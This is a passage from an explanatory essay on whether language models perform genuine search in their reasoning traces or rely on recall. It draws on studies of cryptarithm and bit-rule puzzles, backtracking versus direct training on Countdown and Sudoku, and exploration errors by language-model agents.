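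The author wrote out such searches as reasoning traces and trained a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate them. Eleven trace designs all gave accuracies between 1% and 7%. An audit of 7,566 lines from the model's attempts found that the arithmetic on the main types of line was almost always correct, but the verdict followed from the arithmetic only 16% to 57% of the time, depending on the type. In one line, the model had to find a product ending in 4. It wrote that 6 times 4 ends in 4, then concluded that nothing matched and dropped the correct operation.

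The equivalent error for the travel planner would be "B and C: cost 5, too much" with a budget of 5. The verdict is false even though the sum is right, and the next step would still treat B and C as rejected. The author explains that during training, the network was shown each verdict only in places where it was correct, so it could learn to produce the phrase "none matches" at the right point in a line without learning the condition for using it. The errors appeared when the model had to continue from its own text.

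The author tested whether the search itself was the obstacle by giving the model some or all of the key. With no key, a model trained on the task solved 3% of the puzzles. It solved about 5% with half of the symbols revealed and 57% with all of them. Revealing the whole key turns the search into a left-to-right calculation, but revealing half still leaves some searching to do, which was enough to keep accuracy near zero. There were only 42 test puzzles, but the gap between 5% and 57% is too large to be due to chance.

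The same study got a better result on a different puzzle, in which the model had to find the rule that turns one string of eight bits into another. Handwritten traces produced accuracies of around 5%, because they stated the rule without showing how to find it. Training the model on its own successful attempts raised accuracy from 53% to 68% and cut the share of attempts that ran out of tokens from 18.6% to 0.2%. This may have worked because those traces recorded searches the model could already carry out. On cryptarithms, the model succeeded too rarely to provide such examples, and reinforcement learning failed for the same reason.

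The study's title is broader than its evidence. The experiments used one set of puzzles, a single training run for each setting and a limit of 7,680 tokens. With the same limit and no extra training, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 5% of the cryptarithms, but stronger models have come out since, and a longer trace might help.

The competition's winning entry also doesn't quite fit the author's conclusion that a model that has memorized a catalogue of candidates doesn't learn to search. Its model memorized a catalogue that reduces about 50 billion combinations of digits and operations to 4,205 patterns, each with a short list of possible solutions. In its trace, the model recalls the list for the equation with the fewest possibilities, then checks each entry against the other equations and drops those that fail. Since the 2019 definition sets no minimum number of options, this checking could count as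 a small search in the text among the recalled candidates.

### Whether writing out a search is worth the cost

A model could rely on recall most of the time if its training text contained the searches behind the answers. Xiang and colleagues argue that the text mostly leaves out these searches for hard problems. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that turns around one point of a set until it touches another. The solution takes a few sentences and starts with a line that divides the points into roughly equal halves, a choice that makes sense only after reading the rest of the argument. Only a handful of the more than 600 competitors solved the problem, and most tried standard methods that don't work. The published solution is easy to find, but little has been written about the failed attempts. A model that learned from such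 solutions would need the whole approach before writing its first line.

In 2024, Gandhi and colleagues trained a network on Countdown searches with the dead ends included. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, tested whether such traces are worth the computation. They trained two kinds of small network from scratch, on Countdown and on hard Sudoku boards. The backtracking network learned from the full record of a depth-first search. The direct network learned from the same records with the dead ends removed, leaving only correct solutions.

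At test time, the backtracking network wrote a single trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct network wrote many separate answers, and the researchers counted a success if any was right. They gave both networks the same amount of computation, which favours short answers because each new token attends to every token before it. A 4,000-token trace involves about 8 million pairs of tokens, while four traces of 1,000 tokens involve about 2 million.

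The direct network did better than the backtracking network on Countdown at every level of computation, but the backtracking network did better on Sudoku. The length of the solutions may explain part of the difference. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three operations. If the network gets each one right half the time, an attempt succeeds one time in eight, and ten attempts give about a 74% chance of at least one success. A hard Sudoku board has about 61 empty cells. A network that fills each cell correctly 95% of the time completes only about 4% of boards, and ten attempts raise this to about 36%. A network that can backtrack doesn't need to fill every cell correctly on the first try, because it can go back and correct mistakes.

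The backtracking network had also copied the faults of its examples. The number of wrong solutions it tried on each Countdown puzzle correlated with the number the depth-first search had tried. This is good evidence that the written steps followed the search, but the search was poor. The direct network needed at most ten attempts for most of the puzzles it solved. Picking one of the 1,152 possible paths through a puzzle takes about 10.2 bits of information, and checking ten attempts supplies about 3.3 of them. If only one path is right, the remaining bits, about 7, have to come from what the network learned and computed before an outside program checked anything.

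Qin and colleagues tried two ways of improving the backtracking network. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped, but the network still did worse than the direct one. Leaving the last step of each search branch out of the training traces made it perform about as well. The network could apparently look one step ahead in its activations, so writing that step down had wasted tokens.

Reinforcement learning consistently improved the backtracking network, which found strategies that weren't in its training traces. The direct network became more accurate on its first attempt but gained less from repeated attempts. This fits the argument that reward on whole traces selects the search, because the backtracking network was already writing out its attempts and so gave the reward more search to select from.

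Parallel sampling also depends on a checker outside the network that can recognise a right answer. In Countdown and Sudoku, a short program can check the result, and the selection then happens in code, as it does in a scaffold. For the travel planner, a program could check whether a trip fits the budget, but it couldn't confirm that the trip is the best one without comparing it with others.

### A record of what has been tried

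Agents that act over many steps show how well a model uses the record in its context. Some of their search takes place in the world, but what they try next depends on the history in the prompt. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, placed 13 models on a grid map that they could see only one cell at a time. Tasks were hidden around the map, and the models had to complete some before others to reach a goal. The tasks had meaningless labels such as "YK2A" so that the models couldn't use general knowledge in place of exploration.

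The researchers wanted to count mistakes without assuming that any one strategy was best, so they flagged only moves that no reasonable strategy would include. One part of the measure covers stretches in which the agent makes no progress:

stale score = (links − cells + 1) + repeated links + repeated cells

"Links" and "cells" here mean the distinct ones the agent has used in that stretch. A link or cell counts as repeated from its third use on. Walking once around a square of four familiar cells uses four links and four cells, so the score rises from 0 to 1. Walking back out of a dead end uses one more cell than links, so it does not raise the score. The researchers counted a move as an exploration error if the agent should have been looking for new cells, and as an exploitation error if it should have been returning to a task it could now complete.

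Exploration errors predicted success very well across the 13 models (R² = 0.947), while exploitation errors hardly predicted it (R² = 0.006). This partly follows from the design, since an agent that never finds a task can't complete it. The effect of giving the models a written summary of the map and tasks so far is more informative. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 92.6%, and that of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model from Google, rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. All the information in the summary was already in the history, but the two models had often failed to use it.

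Knowledge could also replace exploration. When Park and colleagues gave the tasks meaningful names from a pasta recipe, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, while the Gemini model's stayed at 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the goal every time in the main experiments, but they searched differently. Claude tended to go straight to places known to be useful, while Gemini continued to explore on the way.

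Other tests from 2026 found similar weaknesses. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple scripted strategies consistently beat language models across several interactive tasks. In a task about finding the highest point of a curve, Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, often settled on a nearby peak and used most of its remaining tries around it. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, had five models run a simulated laboratory with noisy measurements. Three of them used most of their allotted measurements to re-test candidates. When the researchers supplied a list of untried candidates, the re-testing fell, and on real protein data two of the three made much better final choices. A scaffold that runs a tree search keeps such a list in code, whereas these models had to reconstruct it from the history at every step and did so badly.

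Not all newer models have this problem. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) tests agents that uncover a handwritten digit one patch at a time. Claude Fable 5 covered about 80% of the strokes and rarely went back to places it had seen. On the harder level, GPT-5.6 Terra made 46% of its moves to places it had already visited, even with a map. For Gemini 3.6 Flash on the easier level, replacing a written description with a grid map lowered the revisit rate from 16.3% to 6.1%, so the form of the record matters as well as the information in it.

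### Where there is search and where there is recall

The best evidence of search in the text comes from problems that a model solves only some of the time. In the binary-digits problem, changing one sentence changed the likely answer, and the model used its first result to check the second. In Sudoku, a written search did better than repeated guessing that used the same amount of computation. Neither study tested both links, because Bogdan and colleagues didn't check whether each verdict was justified and Qin and colleagues didn't edit the Sudoku traces.

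The imitated cryptarithm traces use the wording of a search but don't follow its logic. The bit puzzles are an intermediate case, because the model learned to search better from its own successful traces, but only up to 68%. The agents did search, but several needed an outside list or map to avoid repeating themselves. Recall probably explains much of the rest, including the candidate lists in the winning cryptarithm entry and GPT-4.1's gains on the pasta recipe.

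The trip with three stops is too small to distinguish search from recall or from a comparison in one pass. A useful version would have twenty stops, which allow over a million combinations, and invented prices. No model could have memorized the answer, and few could work it out before writing. An experimenter could then resample a verdict halfway through the trace and check whether the final trip included stops that the new verdict ruled out.
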